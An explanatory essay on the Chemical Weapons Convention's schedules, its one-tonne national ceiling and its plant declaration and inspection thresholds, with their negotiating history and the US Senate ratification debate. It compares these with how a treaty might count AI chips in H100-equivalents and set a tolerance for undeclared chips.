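# National Ceilings and Plant Thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Whether They Suit Undeclared AI Chips

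## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention control, and why compare it with AI chips?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that outlaws chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they have. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the treaty from day to day. Almost every state in the world has joined, and each state that has is called a State Party. There were 193 States Parties when their annual conference opened on 23 November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS.

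Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (OPCW full-text edition) binds each State Party "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, acquire, stockpile, keep or use chemical weapons, or to pass them to anyone. It also bans military preparations to use them and helping anybody else's programme. Article VI gives every State Party the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for other purposes. This right was necessary because much ordinary industry uses poisonous substances, or substances a reaction or two away from them, and a treaty that banned them by name would have closed factories that make plastics and ink.

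So somebody has to check that the permitted activity is what it appears to be. Each state collects figures from its own companies and sends yearly declarations to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit some of the sites to check them. The OPCW also monitors the destruction of old weapons and investigates reports of chemical weapons use. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that its annual budget was only €83 million and that a quarter of it was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. The Director-General planned to pause operational activities in December 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

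### The three schedules and the fourth group

The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called Schedules 1, 2 and 3. The criteria, set out in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, weigh the risk that a chemical ends up in a weapon against how much civilian use it has.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use. They include mustard gas, VX, ricin and sarin, the nerve agent that a Japanese cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The States Parties also added Novichok-type nerve agents, a change that took effect in June 2020. A state may still keep up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for research, medicine and protection (testing gas masks, for example).

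Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in printing and dyeing, but it is also a precursor, or chemical ingredient, of mustard gas. It is in Schedule 2, which covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities.

Phosgene is in Schedule 3, although armies used it as a choking gas in the First World War. The criteria for Schedules 1 and 3 both begin with a history of production, stockpiling or use as a weapon, and phosgene and sarin both have that history. Phosgene is not in Schedule 1, the strictest list, largely because the chemical industry uses it in bulk to make plastics. The schedules are therefore a poor guide to how poisonous a chemical is.

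A fourth group, "discrete organic chemicals", covers roughly all identifiable carbon compounds that appear in none of the schedules. A state must list any plant site (a whole industrial location, which may hold several separate plants) that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of them in the previous year. A lower threshold of 30 tonnes applies to a single plant making one such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. These elements recur in the classic agents. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The other sites are watched mainly because equipment that makes a harmless compound one year might make a harmful one the next. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that may receive inspectors, explains that their "versatile production capabilities"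 make them relevant.

### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the convention defines chemical weapons. These lists do not, according to the annex that contains them. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

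The Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. It also permits a broad range of purposes: industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Checking whether the quantity fits the purpose catches cases that a test of intention alone would miss. A laboratory working on an antidote can plausibly explain a few grams of nerve agent, but fifty kilograms would be hard to reconcile with that research, whatever purpose the laboratory declared.

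Two accusations from the United Kingdom show how the criterion covers cases that schedules and thresholds miss. Both appear in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026. One concerns Ukraine, whose national report concluded that Russian forces use riot control agents on the battlefield. Police in any member state may use these agents for riot control at home, but Article I forbids them as a method of warfare. The other is that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was "highly likely killed with epibatidine" in 2024. Epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, appears in no schedule. If the accusation is correct, the poison was still a chemical weapon, though the amount was too small for any factory to have to report.

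The Convention's ban on chemical weapons also covers amounts below its reporting thresholds. For example, a state must declare any site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene in a year. Making 25 tonnes does not trigger a declaration, and the plant's owner can expect no routine inspection because of it. But if the owner means to load one of those 25 tonnes into shells, the Convention prohibits that tonne as firmly as it prohibits sarin. A neighbour may lawfully make 50,000 tonnes for plastics, provided that the state declares them and lets inspectors in.

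The only remaining check on amounts below the threshold is the challenge inspection, in which one State Party demands that inspectors visit a site in another, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. According to the UK government guide, no State Party has ever requested one.

### Four uses of a number

The one-tonne, 30-tonne and 200-tonne figures in the Chemical Weapons Convention serve different purposes. A number in a treaty can cap what a state holds, trigger a report, trigger an inspection, or set how much error the other parties will accept.

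| Use of the number | What follows when someone exceeds it | Example in the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | The state is in breach | One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for each State Party |
| Declaration threshold | The state must declare the plant site | 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year at one plant |
| Inspection threshold | The declared plant site becomes open to routine inspection | 200 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals a year |
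| Tolerance | The other parties treat a gap in the accounts as a possible violation | None in the rules for industry |

The ceiling and the tolerance are the easiest pair to confuse because both are maximums for a whole country. The ceiling limits what a state may openly hold, while a tolerance limits how much may be missing from its declarations. Suppose one government declares 600 kilograms of sarin for protective research and can justify that amount. It is within the law because its total is under the one-tonne ceiling. If another government secretly makes 10 kilograms and doesn't declare them, it is in breach, even though its total is 990 kilograms below the ceiling.

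The stock in a warehouse seldom matches the ledger exactly, so inspectors who treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse almost everyone. They need a tolerance, which sets how large a gap is too large. Parts VI to IX of the Convention's Verification Annex, which contain the rules for laboratories and industry, set no such figure.

Two provisions in the OPCW text come close to setting how much unexplained material an inspector should accept, but neither does so. Sites that make Schedule 3 chemicals report their output only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so small errors can go unnoticed. A plant also does not count as a weapons factory merely because a Schedule 1 chemical forms there as an unavoidable by-product, as long as the by-product stays within 3 per cent of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. This second provision covers a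 known impurity rather than unexplained material.

### Counting AI chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, which is what training and running an AI model requires. Developers train their largest models on many thousands of these chips in data centres.

Proposals for international agreements on AI often focus on chips because inspectors can visit them, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagined a few leading countries agreeing that an independent safety auditor must approve any high-risk training run in advance, and suggested that the amount of computing power could be one mark of high risk. To enforce such a rule, states would need to know who could carry out these runs. Baker concentrated on training that requires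 very large numbers of specialised chips, reasoning that verification looks relatively tractable there as long as ordinary commodity chips can't be used to get round the rule.

Baker's model was nuclear arms control, where non-proliferation treaties require states to declare the amount and location of all the nuclear material in their territory. The Convention, by contrast, covers a large civilian industry and deliberately leaves small quantities of many dangerous chemicals unreported. Baker counts it as one of only two major agreements outside the nuclear field since the Second World War that have verification requirements. The drafters of a chip agreement would have to choose between registering every chip and leaving small holdings unregistered, and the Convention is a long-running example of the second approach.

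They would also need a unit. Chips differ greatly in speed, and a bare count would treat ten old ones as the equal of ten new ones. The usual remedy starts from the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of running time

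NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A thousand of them running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100. NVIDIA's older A100 has roughly a third of the H100's peak speed, so three A100s make about one H100-equivalent. The conversion is rough because it varies with the type of arithmetic and ignores memory and the connections between chips, which also affect how well a group of chips can train a model. Still, it weights each chip by its speed, whereas the one-tonne ceiling counts only mass. A kilogram of sarin uses up as much of the tonne as a kilogram of mustard gas, although sarin is far more lethal.

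The count would come out short even with a good unit. Companies and individuals owned a great many chips before any register existed, and some have since resold, scrapped or lost track of them. Others would be in transit or under repair on the day of the count. A government intent on cheating could conceal its own chips among those missing for innocent reasons. Hiding them would not take much room, because a server with eight H100s weighs around 130 kilograms and fits in a van.

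The nuclear record gives some reason to worry about what states do not declare. Baker found that early non-proliferation inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Baker also found that every weapon programme behind those failures was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, and that the strengthened inspection system that followed has had no known major failure.

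Undeclared chips are chips missing from the register, and an agreement needs a rule for them. A tolerance of zero would put every member with a data centre in breach on the first day, most of them because of bad bookkeeping. A generous tolerance would let a cheating state hide chips up to the limit without breaching the agreement. Somebody has to choose a number in between, measured in H100-equivalents. The Convention's one-tonne limit is not a tolerance of this kind.

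## How does the one-tonne national ceiling work, and why one tonne?

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals fill Part VI of the Convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* carries in full. Under paragraph 2, a State Party may make, acquire, keep, transfer or use these chemicals only if it meets four conditions together:

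1. It applies the chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
2. It keeps their types and quantities strictly to what it can justify for those purposes.
3. The total at any given time is no more than one tonne.
4. The total that it acquires in any year is no more than one tonne, counting production, withdrawals from chemical weapons stocks and transfers.

Conditions 1 and 2 resemble the general purpose criterion but are stricter. The permitted purposes don't include industry or farming, so no company may use sarin as an ingredient in any amount. Condition 2 also restricts amounts far below a tonne. A government that held 900 kilograms of VX but could justify only five for research would be in breach, even if it had respected both one-tonne limits.

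### A limit on the stock and a limit on the flow

Either one-tonne limit alone would leave a large gap. If the Convention capped only the stock, a state could make 900 kilograms every month and use up each batch before starting the next. It would never hold more than 900 kilograms, yet its plant would make nearly 11 tonnes a year. The plant would be practised at making nerve agent, and inspectors would struggle to check whether the tonnes no longer in stock had gone into experiments or into shells. If the Convention capped only the amount acquired each year, a state could make a tonne a year, use none of it, and own twenty tonnes after twenty years.

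The two limits work through a simple balance:

stock at end of year = stock at start + amount acquired − amount used, destroyed or sent abroad

A state that starts the year with 700 kilograms and acquires 800 must get rid of at least 500, early enough that its total never exceeds one tonne. Over ten years, a state that starts with none can acquire at most ten tonnes, and if it does, it must have got rid of at least nine by the end. The obvious way to cheat while appearing to keep within the limits is therefore to falsify consumption records. Declared facilities must report how much of each chemical they consumed and for what purpose.

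Withdrawals from weapons stocks count toward the ceiling because some states, including the United States and Russia, joined the convention with large stockpiles awaiting destruction. A kilogram that a government took from an old bomb to test gas masks counted the same as a newly made kilogram. The one-tonne limit applies to all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. A state with 400 kilograms of mustard gas and 500 of sarin has 100 kilograms left for everything else on the list, including any ricin used in its cancer research.

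### The facilities beneath the ceiling

Part VI requires a state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals to do so at a "single small-scale facility", with three exceptions for smaller producers.

| Producer | Number per state | Yearly output | Purposes | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | One | Up to the national limit of one tonne | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Yes |
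| Protective-purpose facility | One | Up to 10 kg | Protective | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | No fixed number | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Laboratories | No fixed number | Less than 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | None |

The single small-scale facility must also be physically small. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up for continuous operation, in which ingredients flow in while product flows out. Without this requirement, the volume limits would limit output less effectively, because a continuous process can make a lot of product in a small vessel, while a batch process has to stop, empty and start again.

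Even so, the limit on vessel size alone would not keep a facility under a tonne a year. If a fifth of the 500 litres came out as finished product, each batch using all the vessels would yield about 100 kilograms, and ten batches would reach the annual limit. The equipment rule makes production slow and the facility easy to recognise, but reports and inspections are still needed to establish how much it has made.

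Negotiators limited the small-scale facility by vessel size because they could not agree on how to define a plant's "production capacity", which depends on the process, the running hours and the product. Thomas Bernauer, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research who followed the talks in Geneva, described several years of failed attempts in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). Instead of production capacity, the negotiators used features that an inspector can see and measure. At the end of 1989, the proposals for the largest permitted vessel were 1, 10 and 100 litres, and the treaty set the limit at 100.

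### Reports, notices and visits

For a new small-scale facility, a state must send the OPCW the precise location, an inventory of the equipment and detailed diagrams at least 180 days before work begins. For a 10-kilogram facility, the deadline is the same, but the state need only send the name, location and a technical description. Any planned change also needs 180 days' notice.

Each of these facilities then requires two annual reports. One covers the past year and is due within 90 days after it ends. For each chemical, it gives the amounts made, consumed and shipped elsewhere in the country, the scheduled ingredients used to make it, the largest quantity stored at any time during the year and the quantity left at the end. The other covers the coming year and is due at least 90 days before it begins. It gives the amounts the facility expects to make and why.

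Transfers abroad follow separate rules, which apply to any amount. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment. The recipient must be a State Party and may not pass the chemical on to a third state. A later addition eases the notice rule for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny quantities for medical and diagnostic work. For 5 milligrams or less, governments can give notice at the time of transfer. Each state also lists the past year's transfers, with the quantity, recipient and purpose of each.

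Inspectors visit the small-scale facility and the 10-kilogram facilities regularly and may install monitoring instruments. How often they visit depends on the chemicals, the facility and the work. At the small-scale facility, their stated aim is to verify that the declared quantities are correct and, in particular, that the total does not exceed one tonne. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they also check that nobody is making an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical or diverting a declared one. Each facility's agreement with the OPCW sets out detailed inspection procedures.

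The addition of Novichok-type agents to Schedule 1 showed how the OPCW handles a missing report. These agents counted toward the one-tonne ceiling from 7 June 2020. In its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the OPCW gave existing undeclared facilities until 2 October 2020 to declare if they meant to continue the work in 2021. If inspectors found that a facility had left the new chemicals out of its report on the past year, they would record an "issue requiring further attention" and keep the file open until the state supplied the missing declaration. The first consequence of an omission is therefore a request for a correction, which is reasonable where the most likely cause is that someone missed a change in the rules.

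States do not have to give a single national total in any of these documents. It has to be calculated by adding up the figures for each facility, and adding maximum stocks can overstate the total because the maxima may fall on different days. For example, if the small-scale facility held at most 600 kilograms of mustard gas, in March, and at most 500 kilograms of sarin, in October, the two maxima add up to 1,100 kilograms, although the facility may never have held more than a tonne on any one day. The year-end figures can be added safely, but they cover only 31 December.

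### The laboratories nobody counts

Paragraph 12 exempts laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year from every declaration and verification duty in Part VI. Unlike the paragraphs on larger producers, it does not require the government's approval either. These laboratories' output still counts toward the national tonne, even though it goes undeclared, because the third and fourth conditions cover everything a state holds or acquires for permitted purposes.

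A state would need 100 of the approved facilities, each producing its limit of 10 kilograms, to reach the one-tonne ceiling, and the OPCW would have a file on every one of them. Each laboratory must stay below 100 grams, so even 10,000 laboratories producing as much as they could would fall just short of the ceiling.

Suppose a country makes 600 kilograms at its small-scale facility, 10 at its protective-purpose facility and 10 at each of twenty pharmaceutical facilities. Its declarations account for 810 kilograms, which leaves 190 kilograms under the one-tonne ceiling for the laboratories. Using that up would take 1,900 laboratories, each making the exempt maximum of 100 grams. If there were instead 200 laboratories making 5 grams each, the undeclared total would be one kilogram. The declarations would be the same in both cases, and nobody has ever had to tell the two apart.

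Paragraph 12 resulted from a long dispute. The GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report from the United States Congress's audit office, traced the draft treaty to a 1984 United States proposal. According to Bernauer, that proposal already allowed government-approved establishments to make laboratory quantities for research, medical or protective work. The Americans argued that limiting each country to a single facility was unrealistic and would interfere with civilian industry, especially the drug industry. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted all production in the single facility.

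The Soviet side began to give way in 1987 and 1988, first over nitrogen mustard, a cancer drug chemically related to mustard gas. Private US-Soviet talks then produced the 100-gram and 10-kilogram thresholds, which entered the draft in 1989. Countries still disagreed over the smallest laboratories, which the Soviet allies and the non-aligned states wanted to check more closely than Western countries did. The Soviet Union was by then willing to do without systematic inspection as long as governments approved and declared each laboratory. The United States wanted no international verification.

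Bernauer gave three reasons for the Western position. Private companies and universities did this research in Western countries, whereas the government ran it in most socialist and non-aligned countries. Drug companies feared for their commercial secrets. And inspecting a laboratory that makes a few grams comes close to verifying that nobody is *developing* a weapon, which many delegations thought impossible.

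Another reason to accept the gap is that a government that wanted a secret tonne could more easily make it in one hidden workshop than collect it from thousands of civilian laboratories, each with staff who might talk. Declaring every laboratory would have meant a lot of paperwork for universities and companies, and it would have done little to find such a workshop, because its owner would not have declared it.

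The negotiators did keep one restriction, that the exempt laboratories may not work for protective purposes. A chemist can make 90 grams of VX for medical research without telling anyone, but a chemist who makes 5 grams to test a gas mask must do it at one of the two facilities where protective work is allowed, both of which inspectors visit. Protective research teaches people how an agent penetrates filters and clothing, which an attacker also wants to know, so it makes sense to watch it more closely. In 1989 a proposal would still have allowed it at up to 20 small laboratories, but the treaty allows it only at the small-scale facility and a single 10-kilogram facility.

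The 100-gram line is harder to defend for poisons far stronger than nerve gas. It is the same for saxitoxin as for mustard gas, although a few milligrams of saxitoxin can kill an adult. On paper, a university may produce tens of thousands of lethal doses of saxitoxin in a year without reporting any. The United States proposed a separate class of "ultra-toxic" chemicals, probably toxins such as ricin and saxitoxin, with a limit of 10 grams a year, but Part VI contains no such class.

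### Where the tonne came from

The idea of a ceiling predates the draft that became the treaty. In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated privately on a ban. In April 1978, American diplomats reported in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1978) that the Soviets had agreed "in principle" to cap the amount of super-toxic chemicals a state could have for protective purposes. The telegram gave no figure for the cap.

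The United States and the Soviet Union had both arrived at one tonne by the early 1980s. In a February 1983 paper on what the treaty should contain, the United States (1983) proposed that each state keep its protective stock to a minimum, with an upper limit of one metric ton. The limit covered both the amount on hand at any one time and amounts "produced, diverted from chemical weapon stocks, or otherwise acquired", an early form of the double limit in paragraph 2. *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a 1984 Soviet pamphlet now online at the Marxists Internet Archive, gives Moscow's position that the total should be minimal and "in no case exceed one ton for each signatory state". That position built on a 1982 draft.

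The American proposal allowed one tonne for protection against chemical weapons only. The Soviet tonne also had to cover industrial, agricultural, medical, research and other peaceful purposes, so it was much tighter for a country with a large drug industry. Both sides wanted production in a single facility, and both applied the limit to "super-toxic lethal" chemicals, which the Americans defined as those with a measured lethal dose of half a milligram or less per kilogram of body weight when injected under the skin. The treaty followed the Soviet approach of one tonne for all permitted purposes together, but replaced the toxicity test with the named chemicals of Schedule 1. This change suited industry, and it means that a newly discovered poison does not fall under the ceiling until the States Parties add it to the list.

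The Soviet Union rejected the American draft of 1984 as soon as it appeared, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*. The draft nevertheless became the basis of the "rolling text", which negotiators in Geneva revised year after year. The one-tonne figure was in that text by August 1989, and Bernauer's list of the many points still in dispute does not include it.

Neither the American paper nor the Soviet pamphlet gives a calculation that leads to one tonne. It is a round number that both rivals found acceptable. A tonne is ample for testing masks, suits, detectors and antidotes, and it was tiny compared with their declared stockpiles, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts at 31,000 tons for the United States and 41,000 tonnes for Russia. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev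 signed an agreement in June 1990, while talks on a total ban continued, to reduce their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each, which is still 5,000 times the ceiling. Armies typically stored agents in bulk containers of about a ton, so a state's whole permitted stock would fit in roughly one container.

The ceiling is the same for every member. China and Luxembourg may each hold one tonne, and the 193 States Parties could together hold 193 tonnes without any of them breaking the limit. A uniform limit was practical because the need for Schedule 1 chemicals hardly grows with a country's size. Testing a new gas mask takes the same amount of agent in a small state as in a large one, and almost no civilian industry needs these chemicals. The equal ceiling also spared the negotiators an argument about who deserved more. The drawback is that ten allied states could lawfully hold ten tonnes between them,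 provided each could justify its own share.

### The same tonne in the definition of a weapons factory

The Convention also uses one tonne in its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. States had to declare, close and destroy any such facility they had possessed since 1 January 1946. Article II, paragraph 8 excludes any facility whose capacity to synthesise the relevant chemicals is less than one tonne, according to the *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, published by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC). Capacity means the amount the plant could make in a year with its actual process.

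The single small-scale facility has its own exemption, because 500 litres of reactor volume could well have a capacity above a tonne a year. Without the exemption, a state would then have had to destroy a plant that Part VI allows it to run.

The exemption spared governments from demolishing old research laboratories and pilot plants, many of which were in buildings with other uses. But a plant that can make 900 kilograms of nerve agent a year may lawfully make no more than 10 kilograms unless it is the state's single small-scale facility, and making any amount for a weapon remains illegal. Article III also required states to declare laboratories and test sites they had used primarily to develop chemical weapons, whatever their capacity.

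This one-tonne threshold applies to each plant, whereas the ceiling applies to the whole country. Five old pilot plants with a capacity of 900 kilograms a year each would all be exempt from destruction, yet together they could make four and a half tonnes a year. Only the ceiling and the limits on where production may happen would bar a country from using all five together.

### The argument in the American Senate

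President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. In the debate that followed, the one-tonne figure took on a role that the negotiators had not written into the treaty. For some years, American officials had judged arms treaties by whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Applying that test to chemical weapons required deciding how much agent was militarily significant.

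General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in August 1994 that the amount of chemical agent needed to have a military impact depended on the size of the target, the weather and terrain, how the attacker delivered the agent and how well the troops could protect themselves. He would not name a fixed amount, but he accepted that even one ton could have a military impact in limited circumstances, and he advised the United States to take the Convention's limit as its guide.

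Rough figures illustrate his point. An American 155-millimetre artillery shell held about three kilograms of sarin, so a tonne would fill some 330 shells. Fired without warning at a crowded port or airfield, they could cause heavy casualties. They would mostly slow down soldiers already wearing masks and protective suits. A long war would use up a tonne almost at once. Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that it had used nearly 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas alone, most of it against Iran in the 1980s.

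James Woolsey, the Director of Central Intelligence, testified in June 1994 that he could not claim high confidence in finding violations, especially small ones. A 1993 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, had concluded that a determined government could use the delays and access rules of challenge inspections to keep a small programme secret.

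Opponents of the treaty made this their main argument. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, expected "outlaw" nations to keep producing and stockpiling chemical weapons despite the treaty, and it wanted the United States to keep its own as a deterrent. Supporters replied that the agencies would have to watch for foreign chemical weapons with or without a treaty, and that declarations and inspections could only help them. They also pointed out that the United States had already committed to destroying its own stock.

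The supporters had the stronger argument. Poor detection is a reason to distrust other states' compliance, but it doesn't mean the United States would detect more by staying outside the convention. The critics were right that a hidden tonne might go undetected, and nobody in the government claimed that one would reliably be found.

The resolution before the Senate in April 1997 included a condition that would have kept the United States out of the treaty until the President could certify high confidence in detecting militarily significant violations. The agencies had testified that they lacked that confidence, so the condition would have amounted to refusing to ratify, and senators voted to strike it. The Senate then consented to ratification on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, five days before the treaty entered into force. In a message the next day, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Clinton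 described the resolution as the product of several months of joint work by the Senate and his administration.

The ceiling made sense as a rough guide to how much matters militarily, but the senators were asking how much a state could hide, which it does not measure. A government that kept a lawful tonne in its small-scale facility and hid another elsewhere would have two. Neither the American paper of 1983 nor the Soviet pamphlet treats one tonne as the amount inspectors could expect to find.

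### Aum Shinrikyo

The Senate had an army in mind as the attacker. While the treaty awaited the Senate's vote, a religious sect in Japan showed that a smaller attacker needed far less. Aum Shinrikyo recruited young scientists, bought chemicals through front companies and made sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. It began with grams in 1993 and produced its largest batch, roughly 30 kilograms, early in 1994. In June that year, its members released sarin at night in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. An eighth victim died years later.

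On 20 March 1995, five members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult carried eleven plastic bags of sarin solution onto Tokyo subway trains and punctured them with umbrella tips. The cult had made the batch in a hurry, and only about a third of the liquid was sarin. The bags held about six or seven kilograms in total, so the attack used about two kilograms of sarin. It killed 13 people and injured thousands.

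Two kilograms is one five-hundredth of the national ceiling. It is a fifth of what one approved 10-kilogram facility may make in a year, or about the yearly limit of twenty exempt laboratories. Even the sect's largest batch was 3 per cent of the ceiling. A ceiling that keeps a state from building up a useful arsenal cannot prevent the production of such small quantities, and neither could any lower ceiling that still left room for research.

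The sect built a plant that it hoped would eventually make around 70 tonnes of sarin, but the plant never worked properly. This suggests that going from kilograms to tonnes is difficult even with money and trained chemists, which is somewhat reassuring for a government worried about armies. It is little reassurance about attacks on cities, because the same two kilograms would probably have killed many more people in Tokyo if the sarin had been purer or spread more effectively.

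The Convention was not yet in force in 1995, and a ceiling on governments would not have bound a sect anyway. The treaty deals with private groups through Article VII, which requires each State Party to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to violate the Convention's prohibitions. Japan passed such a law within weeks of the subway attack and ratified the Convention that September.

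## How do the thresholds for Schedule 2 and 3 plants work?

Aum Shinrikyo's chemists made sarin starting from phosphorus trichloride, which industry uses to make pesticides and flame retardants. Phosphorus trichloride and the other early precursors in their process are in Schedule 3, and later ones are in Schedule 2. Only the final precursor and sarin itself are in Schedule 1, where the one-tonne ceiling applies.

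For substances earlier in the chain, the Convention relies on declaration and inspection thresholds. The figures below come from Parts VII, VIII and IX of the Verification Annex in the OPCW text. Each threshold applies only when a site exceeds it, so a plant that makes exactly 30 tonnes of phosgene triggers neither declaration nor inspection.

| Chemicals | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Activities that count | Years that count |
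|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZ (Schedule 2, part A) | 1 kg | 10 kg | Production, processing, consumption | Any of the past three, or the next |
| Other part A chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Production, processing, consumption | Any of the past three, or the next |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Production, processing, consumption | Any of the past three, or the next |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes across the site | Production | The past year or the next |
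| Unscheduled organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Production by synthesis | The past year |
| All unscheduled organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes across the site | Same as for declaration | Production by synthesis | The past year |

BZ is a drug that causes confusion and hallucinations, and the United States once stockpiled it to incapacitate soldiers. The other two entries in Part A of Schedule 2 are amiton, an insecticide that proved too poisonous for farm use, and PFIB, a lung-damaging gas that forms as an unwanted by-product of making certain fluorinated plastics. Part B contains precursors such as thiodiglycol.

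India's national authority, NACWC, describes the inspection thresholds in *Thresholds* as "generally 10 times" the declaration thresholds. That is right for Schedule 2, but for Schedule 3 the ratio is less than seven. In the last row of the table, the two thresholds are the same because every listed site is open to inspection.

Amounts below the thresholds can still matter in a war. One tonne of thiodiglycol can yield up to 1.3 tonnes of mustard gas, since each thiodiglycol molecule becomes a slightly heavier molecule of mustard. A site that consumes 9 tonnes a year must declare it but can expect no routine inspection, although that is enough to make nearly 12 tonnes of mustard gas. Making that much would put the state far over its Schedule 1 ceiling.

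No threshold applies to past production for chemical weapons. When a state joins, it must declare every plant site that has made any amount of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical for that purpose since 1 January 1946.

### Activities and years

The Convention defines three activities. Production means forming a chemical through a reaction. Processing means treating it physically, for example by purifying it or mixing it into a product, without turning it into another chemical. Consumption means converting it into another chemical by reaction. A company that synthesises thiodiglycol produces it, an ink maker that blends it into ink processes it, and a company that reacts it to make a different compound consumes it. Each company must declare its site if the amount is more than a tonne.

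The members have since settled the borderline cases, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for the government offices that compile declarations, collects their decisions. Production includes making a chemical by a biological process. Repackaging a chemical or distributing it in smaller lots does not count as processing. Destroying a Schedule 2 chemical as waste counts as consumption if the amount is above the threshold. Purifying a chemical inside the plant that made it counts as production, but purifying it at a separate plant counts as processing.

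In 2004 the members decided that a chemical counts as produced even if the plant feeds it straight into the next reaction, provided it is stable enough that someone could isolate it. Many companies make phosgene this way and never store it. For Schedule 2 chemicals made this way, the operator may have no measurement and can declare a figure calculated from the chemistry.

Schedule 3 sites declare only production. A cosmetics company could buy 500 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical common in creams and soaps, and mix it into its products without declaring its site. An ink maker would have to declare after processing just over one tonne of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical. The treaty does not explain the difference, but the reason is probably that a few large plants make most Schedule 3 chemicals and a great many firms buy them, so a rule covering consumption would have required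 thousands of ordinary businesses to declare.

This choice means that buyers can go undeclared. Under these rules, a group like Aum Shinrikyo could buy phosphorus trichloride without its site becoming declarable. The site would have crossed a threshold only by making more than a tonne of a Schedule 2 intermediate, and even the sect's largest batch of sarin needed far less.

Schedule 2 is also stricter because its rules look back three calendar years. If a dye works processed 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2023 and none afterwards, its government still had to declare the site in early 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the site was open to inspection throughout. Many chemical companies use the same equipment for different products in turn, so a site that handled a precursor two years ago probably still has the equipment and staff to do it again. A Schedule 3 site that stops production is no longer covered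 after one year. For unscheduled chemicals, only the past year counts, and companies don't have to forecast anything.

Declarations for past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year. For Schedules 2 and 3, forecasts for the coming year are due 60 days before it begins, and a state must report any additional plans at least five days before work starts. A Schedule 2 site must amend its forecast whenever it expects to handle more than it declared, but a Schedule 3 site must do so only if it expects production to move into a higher reporting range. The top range is "above 100,000 tonnes", so a site that has already declared that range never has to amend its forecast.

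### Why reporting starts lower than inspection

An obvious reason for the gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds is the time and effort an inspection takes, though the treaty doesn't give one. Inspectors may spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site, with access to its records, and the OPCW and the government normally sign an agreement on how inspections there will work. At a Schedule 3 site they have up to 24 hours. A company that handles two tonnes of a precursor can fill in a form at little expense, but visiting every such company would use up the inspectors' time on the smallest operations.

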